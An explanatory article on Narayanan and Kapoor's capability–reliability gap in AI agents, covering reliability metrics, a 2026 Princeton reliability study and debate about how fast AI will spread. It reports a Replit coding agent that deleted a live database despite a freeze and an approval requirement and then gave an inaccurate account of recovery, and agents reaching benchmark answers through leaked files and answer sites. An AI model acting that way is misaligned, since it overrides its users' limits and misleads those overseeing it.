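# Narayanan and Kapoor on the capability–reliability gap in AI agents

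## What is the gap between capability and reliability?

The capability–reliability gap is the difference between what an AI agent can do on some attempts and what it does consistently enough for people to let it work unsupervised. An AI agent is a language model that uses tools such as a browser, code or a database to work towards a goal over several steps. It might book a flight, refund a purchase or fix a program. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, use the gap to help explain why agents with high test scores have so far changed the economy only gradually, and why they expect the wider change to take decades.

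Narayanan is a professor of computer science and directs Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, which Kapoor joined as a doctoral candidate. Their book *AI Snake Oil* appeared in September 2024. In an excerpt published by Princeton Alumni Weekly as *Professor Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor Explain AI*, they argue that software for predicting what people will do fails today and probably always will, because human behaviour is so hard to predict. In April 2025 the Knight First Amendment Institute published their essay *AI as Normal Technology*. The essay compares AI with electricity and the internet, which transformed society gradually, and argues that people can and should stay in control of AI. The response surprised them, and in September 2025 they renamed their newsletter from *AI Snake Oil* to *AI as Normal Technology*. They plan to publish a book-length version of the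 essay in 2027.

### Accuracy and repeated attempts

Developers compare agents on benchmarks, which are sets of tasks with a rule for marking each attempt right or wrong. An agent's accuracy is its average success rate over the set. Language models are partly random, so the same agent can succeed at a task on one attempt and fail on the next. Accuracy doesn't show this variation because it is an average.

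Two other measures show the gap when compared. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts at a task succeeds, and pass^k (pronounced "pass hat k") is the chance that all k succeed. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) introduced pass^k to test customer-service agents, which have to serve customers consistently well. In the benchmark, one language model plays a customer who wants to return a purchase or change a flight, and the agent under test has to handle the request under a written company policy. A program then checks whether the company's database ended up in the one correct state and whether the customer received the necessary information.

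To estimate both measures, a researcher runs each task n times and counts the successes, c. For a single task,

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things out of a. The benchmark score is the average over all tasks. Suppose an agent succeeds on four runs out of five. Six of the ten possible pairs of runs contain two successes, so pass^2 is 0.6. Every pair contains at least one, so pass@2 is 1.

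Pass@k and pass^k are equal for a single attempt, but the gap between them widens as k grows. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* gives the example of an agent that succeeds on 75% of attempts. Its chance of succeeding three times in a row (pass^3) is 0.75³, or about 42%, while its chance of succeeding at least once in three attempts (pass@3) is about 98%. Anthropic's engineers recommend pass@k for tools where one good answer is enough, and pass^k for agents whose users expect the same behaviour every time.

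### How the meaning has shifted

Narayanan and Kapoor's research on agents began with a complaint about accuracy. In *AI Agents That Matter*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2024) re-ran three elaborate coding agents on HumanEval, a benchmark of 164 short programming problems, and compared them with much simpler programs. When its code failed the example tests that came with a problem, one of the simple programs called a model again, up to five times, with gradually more randomness. It did about as well as the best of the elaborate agents, one of which cost more than 50 times as much to run. Retrying works here because the tests expose a wrong answer before anyone relies on it. A high accuracy score can therefore be in effect a pass@k score, which counts a problem as solved if any of k attempts succeeds, and it carries over only to work where a similar check is available.

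They announced that work in July 2024 in AI as Normal Technology's *New paper*, writing that language models could already do many things people want from an assistant but were not reliable enough to make successful products. Their example was a flight-booking agent that calls a model dozens of times for each booking. If each call has an independent 2% chance of going wrong, thirty calls all go right in only 55% of bookings, and fifty calls in 36%. A product could therefore fail often even if its model rarely made mistakes. Independence is a strong assumption, though, since an agent that notices a bad result can sometimes correct it.

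In their August 2024 post *AI companies are pivoting from creating gods to building products. Good* on AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor distinguished capability from reliability by how often a system succeeds. A system that performs a task correctly 90% of the time is capable of the task but cannot do it reliably. They thought the techniques that get a system to 90% were unlikely to get it to 100%, because perfect accuracy is intrinsically hard for systems that learn statistically from data. Advertisers and weather forecasters can still benefit from an imperfect system if it is better than the previous one. But consumers expect a product to behave like ordinary software, and they will abandon an AI travel agent that books the correct destination only 90% of the time. Narayanan and Kapoor considered it an open question whether anyone could build a fully predictable system out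 of components that behave randomly.

Engineers often count such success rates in nines, so 99% is two nines and 99.9% is three. The unit is useful because each extra nine cuts failures to a tenth. An agent that handles 1,000 requests fails on 100 at a 90% success rate, 10 at 99% and 1 at 99.9%.

A month later, the Princeton group also examined consistency in *CORE-Bench* (2024), which tests whether agents can reproduce the results of published scientific papers from their code and data. On the hardest version, an agent built on GPT-4o, then a leading model, solved 22% of tasks in a single attempt but only 9% in all three of three attempts (pass^3). The researchers described the remaining problem as getting agents to consistently solve the tasks they are "capable" of solving. An agent could thus be unreliable even on tasks it had shown it could do.

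In the April 2025 essay, Narayanan and Kapoor use "capability-reliability gap" to mean the delay between a working demonstration and a dependable product, a delay best measured in years. They introduce the term after discussing self-driving cars, which needed more than two decades of development on real roads, and call the gap a major barrier to useful agents. They concede that booking travel and serving customers are far less consequential than driving, but mistakes there are still serious enough that a company cannot easily deploy an agent and have it learn from experience.

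The emphasis had moved again by 2026, when Rabanser, Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues borrowed four properties of reliability from fields such as aviation and nuclear power in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*. An agent is consistent if it behaves the same way on repeated runs, and robust if it copes with reworded instructions or faulty tools. It is predictable if its stated confidence is a guide to whether it has succeeded, and safe, in the paper's narrow sense, if its failures do limited harm. The team measures these properties with twelve metrics designed to be independent of accuracy. In *New Paper*, a February 2026 post about the work, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan distinguish accuracy, which concerns how often an agent fails, from reliability, which concerns how it fails.

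The 2024 usage is closer to the classical engineering definition, in which reliability is the chance that a system will work without failure for a stated time under stated conditions. Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that they depart from this definition, which they argue does not yet fit agents. An agent may reach the right outcome by an unsafe route, and nobody has settled whether that counts as a failure. There is also no fixed list of the tasks an agent will meet, and the websites and software around it keep changing. Rabanser and colleagues therefore offer their metrics as a working measure and leave the formal definition for later.

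The shift affects what would count as closing the gap. An agent whose accuracy rises from 90% to 99.9% has nearly closed it in the August 2024 sense. In the 2026 sense, the gap could narrow while accuracy stayed at 90% if failures became easier to predict or less harmful. The delay described in the 2025 essay might remain after both improvements, since a company would still have to turn the agent into a product and learn where it can trust it. These differences shrink near 100% accuracy, because an agent that never fails is also perfectly consistent. Rabanser and colleagues say that for unsupervised, high-stakes work, reliability stops being a separate concern at 99.9% to 99.999% accuracy (three to five nines).

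### Two agents with the same accuracy

At any accuracy below that, two agents with the same score can fail in different ways. Suppose a company receives ten kinds of request in equal numbers. Agent A has a 0.9 probability of solving a request of any kind, independently on each attempt. Agent B always solves nine of the ten kinds and never solves the tenth.

| | Accuracy | pass^5 | pass@5 |
|---|---|---|---|
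| Agent A | 0.90 | 0.59 | 0.99999 |
| Agent B | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |

In five attempts, A has a 0.9⁵, or 0.59, chance of succeeding every time and a 1 − 0.1⁵, or 0.99999, chance of succeeding at least once. B's chances are the same for any number of attempts, because every attempt at the same request ends the same way.

B is easier to deploy. If the company tests each kind of request a few times before launch, it will see B fail every time on the tenth kind, and it can send those requests to its staff and leave the rest to B. Testing A would show only that about one attempt in ten fails, with no pattern to act on. Each agent would fail on about 100 of 1,000 requests, but the company would know in advance which requests B would fail on, while someone would have to check all 1,000 of A's results to find the failures.

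An unreliable agent can also treat identical cases differently. Rabanser and colleagues describe an imaginary airline agent that approves a refund request on three attempts out of five and denies the same request on the other two. Customers in the same position could get different answers, and the airline could face legal claims and a damaged reputation.

B's advantage depends on whether the company can recognise a request of the tenth kind when it comes in. If the company can easily and reliably check each answer, A is better, because the company can run it again until an answer passes. Five attempts will nearly always be enough, whereas running B again doesn't help. Programmers can often check answers with software tests, but a traveller buying a non-refundable ticket usually has no such check.

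Actual agents fall somewhere between A and B. *E-Bench* (2026) is a benchmark of multi-step tasks in product software. In July 2026, the model Kimi-K3 ranked first on it, with an average success rate of 73.8%. Kimi-K3 succeeded at least once in three attempts on 87.6% of tasks, and all three times on 58.8%. An agent like A, with a 73.8% chance of success on every task, would have scored about 98% and 40%. One like B would have scored 73.8% on both. The difference between Kimi-K3's two scores is the share of tasks, about 29%, on which it sometimes succeeded and sometimes failed. For GPT-5.5, which ranked second, that share was about 25%.

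### Augmentation and automation

An unpredictable failure matters more in automation, where the agent's output takes effect unchecked, than in augmentation, where a person checks the output first.

A coding assistant is the standard example of augmentation. If one suggestion in ten is wrong, the programmer finds the error by reading the code or running the tests, discards the suggestion and loses a few minutes. Rabanser and colleagues credit this human check for the wide adoption of coding assistants despite their imperfect reliability, and their February 2026 post describes a reliability "discount" for tools whose output someone reviews. The discount doesn't apply to a travel-booking agent that works alone. At the same error rate, it books one trip in ten wrongly, and the traveller may notice only after paying.

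One remedy is to have the traveller approve each booking, which turns automation back into augmentation. Narayanan and Kapoor described the problem with this in AI as Normal Technology in August 2024. When errors have serious consequences, the user has to supervise the agent closely, but frequent interruptions make a product annoying. Past a certain point, checking the agent's work takes as long as doing it. Augmentation also tolerates lower reliability only if the user actually reviews the output, and a programmer who accepts every suggestion unread has automated the job even if the tool was meant to assist.

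A coding tool can also become a form of automation because of the access it has. Fortune (2025) reported that in July 2025 a coding agent from the company Replit deleted a live database while the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was trying it out. The database held records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. A freeze on all changes was in force, and the agent had been explicitly told not to proceed without human approval. The agent then told Lemkin that restoring the earlier version would not work, but he recovered the data manually.

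Nobody reviewed the agent's command before it ran on the live database, so for that one step the coding assistant was an automated system. An accuracy score would count the deletion as one failed attempt, the same as a misspelled variable name. The mistaken answer about recovery made matters worse because the user had no reason to doubt it. The account rests largely on Lemkin's own posts, and a single case can't show how often agents do such things. But Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, accepted that the deletion had happened and called it unacceptable. He announced an automatic separation between development and live databases, improvements to the rollback system, and a mode in which the agent can plan but not change the code. These safeguards limit the damage a bad command can do, even if the agent issues bad commands as often as before.

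## How large is the gap, and is it closing?

In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser and colleagues tested many models to see whether agents are becoming more reliable. In the final version, published at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, they conclude that two years of rapid gains in accuracy brought only small gains in reliability. Their data show reliability lagging behind accuracy, but the size of the lag depends heavily on the choice of metrics.

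### How the study worked

The team used two benchmarks to test 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between March 2024 and May 2026. The first was a set of 165 questions from GAIA, each with one short correct answer that an agent has to find by browsing the web, reading files or running code. The second was the airline part of τ-bench, the customer-service test that introduced pass^k. The team kept only 26 of its 50 tasks because Cuadron and colleagues had found errors, such as wrong answer keys, in the other 24.

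The software came from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), the Princeton group's project for comparing agents under standard conditions. The *HAL* page lists 26,597 agent runs on nine benchmarks. The group has paused adding new models to HAL while it focuses on reliability.

In the reliability study, each agent was to attempt every task five times under identical conditions. Where a model allowed it, the team set the temperature, which controls how randomly the model chooses its words, to zero. The team then varied the conditions. It had GPT-4o write five paraphrases of each task in the style of a hurried user, with typos and abbreviations. One program injected faults such as timeouts and server errors into calls with a probability of 0.2, and another changed date formats and the names of data fields. After each task, the agent rated its confidence in its answer from 0 to 100.

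From these runs the team calculated its twelve metrics of consistency, robustness, predictability and safety. Outcome consistency is the simplest of the consistency metrics. If p is the share of runs in which an agent succeeds at a task, the task scores

(2p − 1)²

and the agent's score is the average over all tasks. Five successes or five failures score 1, a split of four to one scores 0.36, and a split of three to two scores 0.04. Other consistency metrics compare the actions an agent takes on each run, their order, and the time and money it spends.

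Robustness metrics are ratios. For prompt robustness, the team divides accuracy on the paraphrased tasks by accuracy on the originals and caps the result at 1, so an agent that falls from 80% to 60% scores 0.75.

The predictability score is 1 minus the average squared difference between an agent's confidence and the result, with success counting as 1 and failure as 0. This is a version of the Brier score. If an agent is 90% confident, the squared difference is 0.01 when it succeeds and 0.81 when it fails.

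For safety, GPT-4o checks the record of each run for rule violations, such as an incorrect refund or a skipped identity check. The safety score is 1 minus the product of the share of tasks with a violation and the average severity of those violations.

The overall reliability score, R, is the plain average of consistency, robustness and predictability. Rabanser and colleagues treat safety as a separate requirement because an average can hide rare disasters. An agent that does catastrophic harm 1% of the time and behaves safely otherwise would still score well.

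### What the team found

On Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the study's dashboard, accuracy averaged over the two benchmarks ranges from 16.7% for Claude 3 Haiku, the oldest model, to 80.0% for Gemini 3.5 Flash, the newest. Overall reliability ranges only from 0.69 to 0.87, and outcome consistency from 0.55 to 0.87.

The best outcome consistency score, 0.87, means that an agent's result changed between runs on 14% to 20% of tasks, depending on how evenly the runs split. A score of 0.55 means it changed on 47% to 70%. Agents were also more consistent in the kinds of action they took than in the order they took them.

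The overall reliability score doesn't measure how often an agent succeeds, and a high score doesn't mean that the agent is ready for use. In Princeton University's *Benchmark* table for GAIA, one agent scored 0.82 for reliability but answered 25.7% of the questions correctly. Gemini 3.1 Pro has the same reliability score and answered 76.2% correctly.

Reliability also improved least on GAIA. Princeton University's *Provider* page for Google shows that between Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro, the share of GAIA questions answered wrongly fell from 47.5% to 23.8%, but reliability rose only from 0.78 to 0.82. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable on GAIA than their predecessors. Reliability improved more on τ-bench, perhaps because an airline agent has a short list of permitted actions while a GAIA agent can go anywhere on the web.

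Safety improved more clearly. Claude 3 Haiku broke at least one rule on 64% of tasks, according to Princeton University's *Claude 3 Haiku on τ-bench (airline, clean)*, while GPT-5.5 did so on 6%, according to the university's *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)*. GPT-5.5's violations were almost as serious, with an average severity of 0.6 compared with 0.7 for Claude 3 Haiku, on a scale where 0.5 is medium and 1 is high. Incorrect charges and refunds were the most common violation for all models.

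### Why paraphrases did more damage than faults

Rabanser and colleagues found that the average agent kept about 97% of its accuracy on GAIA when they injected faults, but only 82% when they reworded the questions. They find this counterintuitive, since a server error is a real obstacle and rewording a question doesn't change its meaning.

This is partly because the fault test was mild. In the paper's pseudocode, the program that injects a fault also retries the call up to three times, with a 30%, 50% and then 70% chance of success. With a 20% chance of a fault, the chance that a call ends in failure is 0.2 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3, or about 2%. An agent that does get an error message also knows to try again, whereas an agent that misreads a question gets no such warning.

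When tasks were paraphrased, GPT-5.5 lost about 9% of its accuracy on GAIA but none on τ-bench. The paper attributes this difference to the tasks. On τ-bench, a reworded request to an airline still leads to one of a few valid actions, so a slight misreading does little harm. On GAIA, a slight misreading can start the agent on a different web search, and later steps build on the mistake. Some of the loss may also come from the paraphrases themselves. GPT-4o, which wrote them, was told to preserve all the information, but if it made a detail vaguer, the agent was answering a harder question.

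### Better calibrated, but no better at spotting failures

An agent is well calibrated if it succeeds about as often as its reported confidence implies, for example on 80% of the tasks where it reports 80% confidence. Discrimination is the ability to give higher confidence to successes than to failures. An agent can be well calibrated without this ability. If it reports 80% confidence on every task and succeeds on 80% of them, it is perfectly calibrated, but a company can't use its confidence to choose which answers to check.

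Newer models are generally better calibrated. Their discrimination, or how well their confidence separates successes from failures, improved on τ-bench but stagnated or got worse on GAIA. When each success on GAIA was paired with each failure, Gemini 2.5 Flash gave the success higher confidence in 77% of pairs. Gemini 3.5 Flash did so in only 57%, not much better than chance, even though calibration rose from 0.63 to 0.79 between the two models.

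Rabanser and colleagues suggest that later stages of training have reduced overconfidence. Calibration can also improve without any change in the confidence an agent reports. An agent that always reports 80% confidence becomes perfectly calibrated if its accuracy rises from 50% to 80%. Discrimination requires the agent to recognise which tasks it got wrong, and on the open web it may have little evidence of this. In τ-bench, the simulated customer's replies can provide some. GPT-5.5 scored 0.72 for discrimination there, against 0.57 for GPT-5.2 in Princeton University's *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)*.

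### Corrections since the preprint

The preprint's formula for outcome consistency contained a mistake. It divided the variance of an agent's results by the largest variance possible at that success rate, then subtracted the ratio from 1. But the team used sample variance, which is meant for estimating the variance of a wider population from a small sample. For pass-or-fail results over five runs, sample variance is always 5/4 of the largest possible variance, so any mix of passes and failures scored 1 − 1.25, or −0.25, which the formula raised to 0. An agent that succeeded four times out of five got the same score as one that succeeded three times.

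The preprint's consistency formula in effect measured the share of tasks on which all five runs agreed. Four readers independently reported the error, and the team replaced the formula with (2p − 1)², which gives a task with four successes in five runs a score of 0.36. The consistency scores in the team's February 2026 post use the old formula and are out of date.

The team also found three ways agents could reach the answers to GAIA questions. Each task's folder included a file with the correct answer. File paths contained the benchmark's name, from which an agent could infer that it was taking a test. And in many cases agents went straight to a website that hosted a copy of the answers. The team removed the answer files and the name from the paths, and blocked common sites that host GAIA. It also fixed faults that had held agents back, including a missing software component that made every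 task with an Excel spreadsheet fail.

HAL had an earlier leak of this kind. In December 2025, the group withdrew the results of one τ-bench agent because the agent's instructions included examples from the test, according to Princeton University's *TAU-bench Airline* page.

The τ-bench scores on the dashboard appear to come from three runs per task, not the five described in the paper. GPT-5.5's accuracy of 79.5% matches 62 successes in 78 attempts (three runs of 26 tasks), but no whole number of successes in 130 attempts (five runs). Either way, 26 tasks are too few for small differences between models on τ-bench to mean much.

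### Does reliability really lag?

Comparing the two ranges directly exaggerates the lag, because reliability started much closer to its maximum. Unreliability (1 − R) fell 58%, from 0.31 for the lowest-scoring agent to 0.13 for the highest, while the failure rate fell 76%, from 83.3% to 20.0%. By this measure, reliability still improved less.

The consistency formula also affects the comparison. An agent that always fails is perfectly consistent, so a weak agent can lose consistency as it improves. One that goes from failing a task every time to solving it half the time falls from 1 to nearly 0 on that task, and it recovers only as it approaches success every time. The dashboard scores show this pattern:

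| Accuracy | Number of agents | Outcome consistency | Predictability | Robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 30% | 3 | 0.73 | 0.49 | 0.93 |
| 44% to 72% | 8 | 0.68 | 0.71 | 0.91 |
| Above 74% | 4 | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.95 |

Claude 3 Haiku had an outcome consistency of 0.84 on GAIA, tied for the highest in the study, because it failed so regularly. For agents already above 74% accuracy, further gains should mostly raise consistency, so the lag may shrink.

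Robustness had almost no room to improve because it averaged 0.93 even among the weakest agents. It makes up a third of R, so this limits how much the overall score can rise. A harder set of faults might have revealed more progress.

For a company that wants to know which answers to check, the lag is larger than the headline figures suggest, because the predictability score partly reflects accuracy. An agent that reports 100% confidence on every task has a predictability score equal to its accuracy, so it seems more predictable whenever it solves more tasks. Predictability accounts for about three-quarters of the difference between the lowest and highest overall scores. If discrimination replaced the Brier score in the average, Gemini 3.5 Flash would have an overall reliability of 0.76 and Claude 3 Haiku 0.74, despite a difference of 63 percentage points in accuracy.

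### How the authors could be wrong

In their February 2026 post, Rabanser and colleagues gave three reasons why they could be wrong. The first is that their choice of metrics is partly subjective. They settled the list before running any experiments so that their expectation of slow progress couldn't influence it, but another reasonable list could still give a different answer, as the comparison with discrimination shows.

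Second, reliability might stop mattering once accuracy is high enough. A company might tolerate a 1% failure rate even if the failures were completely unpredictable. The authors disagree when the work is unsupervised and high-stakes. They think such work needs three to five nines (99.9% to 99.999%), and they doubt that agents built on language models are on course to reach that. In the appendix, they respond to a stronger form of the objection, that sufficiently capable models will be reliable anyway. They accept this for a model that is always right. But they argue that imperfect models with the same accuracy can still differ as agents A and B do, and that researchers will keep designing harder benchmarks on which no model is close to perfect. However, a company needs an agent to be accurate on its own tasks, which may be much easier than the newest benchmark.

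Their third reason is that even if reliability improves more slowly than accuracy, it may not be improving slowly. When they wrote the post, a straight-line extension of the trend reached 100% reliability in three years. They reject that extrapolation because they expect each additional nine to be as hard as the last, so that going from 99% to 99.9% takes about as much work as going from 90% to 99%. If so, the curve will flatten near the top even if researchers keep cutting unreliability at a steady rate, and the flattening alone would not show that progress had stalled. Two years of scores, none above 0.87, are not enough to test that assumption.

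The appendix also considers the objection that reliability isn't always desirable. A brainstorming tool that gave the same ideas every time would be very consistent but not much use. Its answer is that users can drop or reweight any metrics that don't suit their purpose. The objection also applies to the paper's own average. Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 0.85 for reaching the same outcome on repeated runs but only 0.63 for taking the same steps in the same order. Its average is lower because its methods vary, which matters to an auditor but may not matter to a customer.

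Another limitation is that, for each benchmark, the team used only one scaffold (the software that connects a model to its tools and manages its steps). A better scaffold can change results a great deal. The Princeton group declared its own CORE-Bench solved after it corrected some grading errors and Claude Opus 4.5 did far better with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, than with the group's scaffold. That result shows a gain in accuracy but not how consistency would change. By contrast, setting the temperature to zero may have made some agents look more reliable than they would be in normal use.

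### Newer models and longer tasks

The study does not cover the latest models. In late November 2026, the newest entries on its dashboard were still GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7, with a note that the team had not yet evaluated Claude Opus 4.8. The dashboard also had no results for Claude Opus 5, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol or GPT-6 Astra, all of which appear in Anthropic's published comparisons for Opus 5.5. Whether these models continue the trend is unknown.

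Some of the same researchers have also tested what agents can do at their best. In April 2026, Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues introduced CRUX in *Open-world evaluations for measuring frontier AI capabilities*. The project sets agents long tasks in real settings. For the first test, they asked an agent to build a simple iPhone app and get it into Apple's App Store, which meant signing the app, publishing a privacy policy, filling in Apple's forms and passing the company's review.

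The agent succeeded, and the app became available like any other. The test cost about $1,000, but only $25 of that went to building and submitting the app. Most of the rest was spent checking the status of the submission. The agent made two errors, one of which required a person to step in: it forgot where the correct login details were stored, and it invented a phone number for Apple's reviewers.

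Kapoor and colleagues say such tests can find the upper limit of what agents can do, and so give early warning of abilities that may soon be common. They told Apple about the result a month before publication because app stores might face a flood of automated submissions. A spammer can profit from an agent that succeeds only occasionally, but a software company that wanted to leave its releases to the agent would need to know how often it succeeds, and one attempt isn't enough to measure that. The company would also want to know about the invented phone number, which a benchmark would have missed if it checked only whether the app was published.

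## Why would the gap make AI spread slowly?

Narayanan and Kapoor expect slow economic change even if AI research keeps moving fast. Their Knight First Amendment Institute essay divides the path from research to economic effect into four stages. In invention, researchers develop new methods, such as language models. In innovation, developers build products that use those methods. In adoption, a person or firm decides to use a product. In diffusion, use spreads through society, which can require changes to firms, norms and laws. Each stage has its own speed limits, and the later stages also hold back the earlier ones because developers learn what to fix from real use.

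The capability–reliability gap is only one of these speed limits. Narayanan, in *AI as Normal Technology*, the slides for a World Bank talk, lists it separately from learning curves, safety, organisational change, and laws and norms. Some of the limits would slow down even an agent that never made a mistake:

| Cause of delay | Case in the essay | Would it slow a perfectly reliable agent? |
|---|---|---|
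| Some errors appear only in real use | Epic's sepsis tool | Only while people check that it has no such errors |
| Costly errors restrict how fast real use can expand | Self-driving cars | Only until its record convinces regulators and customers |
| Firms have to reorganise work around the technology | Electric factories | Yes |
| Laws and privacy concerns restrict use | Medical devices and health data | Partly, since privacy rules would still apply |

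Checking an agent's reliability can take a long time even if the agent never fails. Suppose a company wants 95% confidence that an agent fails on fewer than one task in 1,000. The agent has to complete about 3,000 tasks in a row without a failure, because one that failed exactly once per 1,000 tasks on average would have about a 5% chance (0.999³⁰⁰⁰) of completing them all. For one failure in 100,000 (five nines), the company needs about 300,000 tasks, and they have to resemble the work the agent will do later.

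*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* is the AI Futures Project's reply to the essay. The same group produced *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI systems take over AI research and surpass people within a few years. The group thinks the average firm matters little because the important adopters in its scenario are AI companies, governments and armed forces, all of which it expects to move quickly.

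### Errors that appear only in real use

Epic, which makes software for hospital records, developed a tool to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool seemed highly accurate in internal tests, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of sepsis cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alerts. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics. In old records, the prescription indicated which patients had sepsis, but in live cases the tool was supposed to alert doctors before they prescribed antibiotics.

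Repeating the same tests would not have exposed this fault, since the tool could have given identical answers every time. The case is therefore about dependable performance in real conditions, which is broader than consistency between runs. Narayanan and Kapoor also looked at about 50 applications that predict what individuals will do, such as commit a crime or mistreat a child. Most still relied on decades-old statistical techniques. They think safety is a major reason, because a complex model is hard to test for every situation that might arise.

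The AI Futures Project thinks these examples reflect conditions in the 2010s that no longer hold. A hospital had to buy a sepsis tool, install it and train staff to use it, whereas a doctor can open a chatbot without asking anyone. The group cites surveys in which 76% of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, 62% of programmers used AI to help write code, and use among legal professionals rose from 19% to 79% in a year. It concludes that the boldest adopters determine how fast AI spreads. It also points to the chatbot Grok, which called itself "MechaHitler" after an untested update. Grok went offline briefly, but millions of people kept asking it factual questions after it returned.

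Narayanan and Kapoor answered in a September 2025 guide on AI as Normal Technology that it matters what doctors use AI for. A majority of doctors in an American Medical Association survey used AI, but that included transcribing dictated notes. About 12% asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% in 2023. Narayanan and Kapoor consider this use sensible because even unreliable AI can help a doctor notice a mistake.

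The figures of 76% and 12% are so far apart that the surveys probably asked different questions or reached different doctors. But both sides describe similar behaviour. A doctor who is a member of the AI Futures Project reports that colleagues type a treatment plan into a chatbot and ask it to check for red flags. This is augmentation, and it shows that unreliable AI can spread quickly, without permission, when a professional still makes the decision, but not that doctors leave decisions to AI.

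The group's better example is the US tariffs of April 2025. Several news outlets noticed that the formula behind them matched what popular chatbots suggested. The government denied using AI. If officials did use it, a single chatbot session affected world trade, and average adoption rates would be a poor measure of AI's influence.

### Learning to drive

Narayanan and Kapoor contrast self-driving cars with AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself. AlphaZero played better than any person after a few hours of training. Self-driving cars improve through a similar loop, in which better software lets the cars drive in harder conditions, where they collect data used to improve the software further. That loop has taken more than two decades. Developers could make each round of driving only somewhat larger than the last, because a crash can kill someone, whereas losing a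 practice game does no harm.

The AI Futures Project replies that teenagers learn to drive within months, even with only occasional practice, and some drive tolerably after 10 to 20 hours. If people can learn this fast, the group argues, self-driving cars must have developed slowly because of poor data efficiency, meaning that the software learns little from each example. The group sees no reason why data efficiency should stay at its present level or stop improving once it reaches the human level.

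This is a good objection to the idea that learning a dangerous task must take two decades. A teenager starts with years of experience seeing and moving, but future AI systems might also start with a lot of relevant knowledge. The objection is weaker when applied to the time it takes to show that a driver is safe. An examiner can pass a teenager after a short test because people know roughly how human drivers fail, and one bad driver endangers only the people nearby, whereas a flaw in self-driving software is present in every car that runs it. AI systems that learned from less data would need less driving practice, but developers would still need many miles of driving to show that serious failures are rare, unless simulations or formal proofs could replace some of them.

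The history of the self-driving industry also counts against the claim that the boldest companies determine how fast a technology spreads. Narayanan and Kapoor compare four companies. Waymo was cautious and had the best safety results. Cruise expanded more aggressively, lost its licence and was due to shut down in 2025. Uber had to sell its self-driving unit, which had a notoriously lax safety culture. Tesla was also aggressive and faced lawsuits and regulatory scrutiny, but remained in the business. Narayanan and Kapoor believe that safety helped cause commercial success. Four companies are too few to establish this, but regulators clearly could stop a bold company from operating its cars.

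Waymo's later record supports parts of both views. In *Lab vs. Life*, a 2025 assessment of the essay for Second Thoughts, the technology writer Steve Newman noted that Waymo's cars were still not available for freeways or snow. By November 2026 they were giving more than half a million rides a week, Fortune reported in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans...* In Waymo's own analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles, its cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers.

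On November 11, California nevertheless barred Waymo's cars from freeways. Several had driven into a construction closure, and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo said there were no injuries or collisions. It then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide for the second time that year.

An unusual situation exposed a failure in Waymo's cars after hundreds of millions of miles, as Narayanan and Kapoor would expect, and a good average record did not prevent the ban. But Waymo could run a large business without first mastering freeways. It kept operating on city streets, where its cars were dependable enough. Companies can divide other jobs in the same way and automate the easier part first, so a remaining gap need not delay all automation.

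Two decades is probably also too long an estimate for most software agents. Much of that time passed before current AI methods existed, and few office mistakes are as dangerous as a car crash.

### Reorganising work

The essay's main historical precedent, the adoption of electricity, has little to do with reliability. Narayanan and Kapoor cite the economic historian Paul David, who found that electricity's productivity benefits took nearly 40 years to appear after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station. Factory owners who switched to electricity gained little at first. The large gains came when they redesigned whole factories around production lines, which also required new ways of managing, hiring and training workers. They would have needed to make these changes even if electric motors had been perfectly reliable.

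Narayanan's slides include a more recent example. In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists, because deep learning would outperform them within five years. Official projections now show the profession growing for decades. Narayanan suggests that a job may be more than a bundle of tasks, and doesn't attribute the projected growth to anything radiologists have been shown to do better than AI.

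Another obstacle is that much of an organisation's knowledge is not written down, so developers may have to adapt an agent separately to each workplace. In their 2025 guide, Narayanan and Kapoor add that AI often speeds up steps that earlier software had already made fast, while regulation or other outside constraints delay the rest of the process.

The AI Futures Project thinks AI avoids most of this delay because it is general and, in some ways, similar to a person. A lawyer can consult a chatbot as easily as she can consult a paralegal, without reorganizing the office. Newman raises the possibility that AI might adapt to a job, whereas earlier technologies forced firms to restructure the job. New companies might also ignore the rules and outcompete cautious ones, as Uber did when it ignored taxi laws.

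AI tools that are easy to adopt because they need no change in how people work may bring only modest gains. Factory owners who replaced a steam engine with an electric motor but changed nothing else saw little benefit. If AI follows the same pattern, chatbots will spread through existing jobs long before firms get the larger gains that come from reorganising those jobs.

Newman concludes that the disagreement mostly depends on one prediction and one choice. The prediction is that there is no fast path to AI general and intelligent enough to break the pattern of earlier technologies. The choice is to keep people in the loop and maintain other safety measures, even when capable AI makes it tempting not to. This choice matters because the reliability gap delays automation only if firms refuse to use agents that make too many mistakes, since a firm that tolerates the mistakes can automate at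 once.

### How much work AI does

The two sides also disagree about how to measure diffusion. Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish having access to AI from using it. In August 2024, 40% of US adults used generative AI, but it assisted with only 0.5% to 3.5% of work hours. Almost a year after ChatGPT first offered "thinking" models, which reason at length before answering, fewer than 1% of users chose one on any given day. The AI Futures Project objects that time is a poor measure of importance, since the average person spends only a few minutes a week on Amazon. It suggests looking at what people are willing to pay instead.

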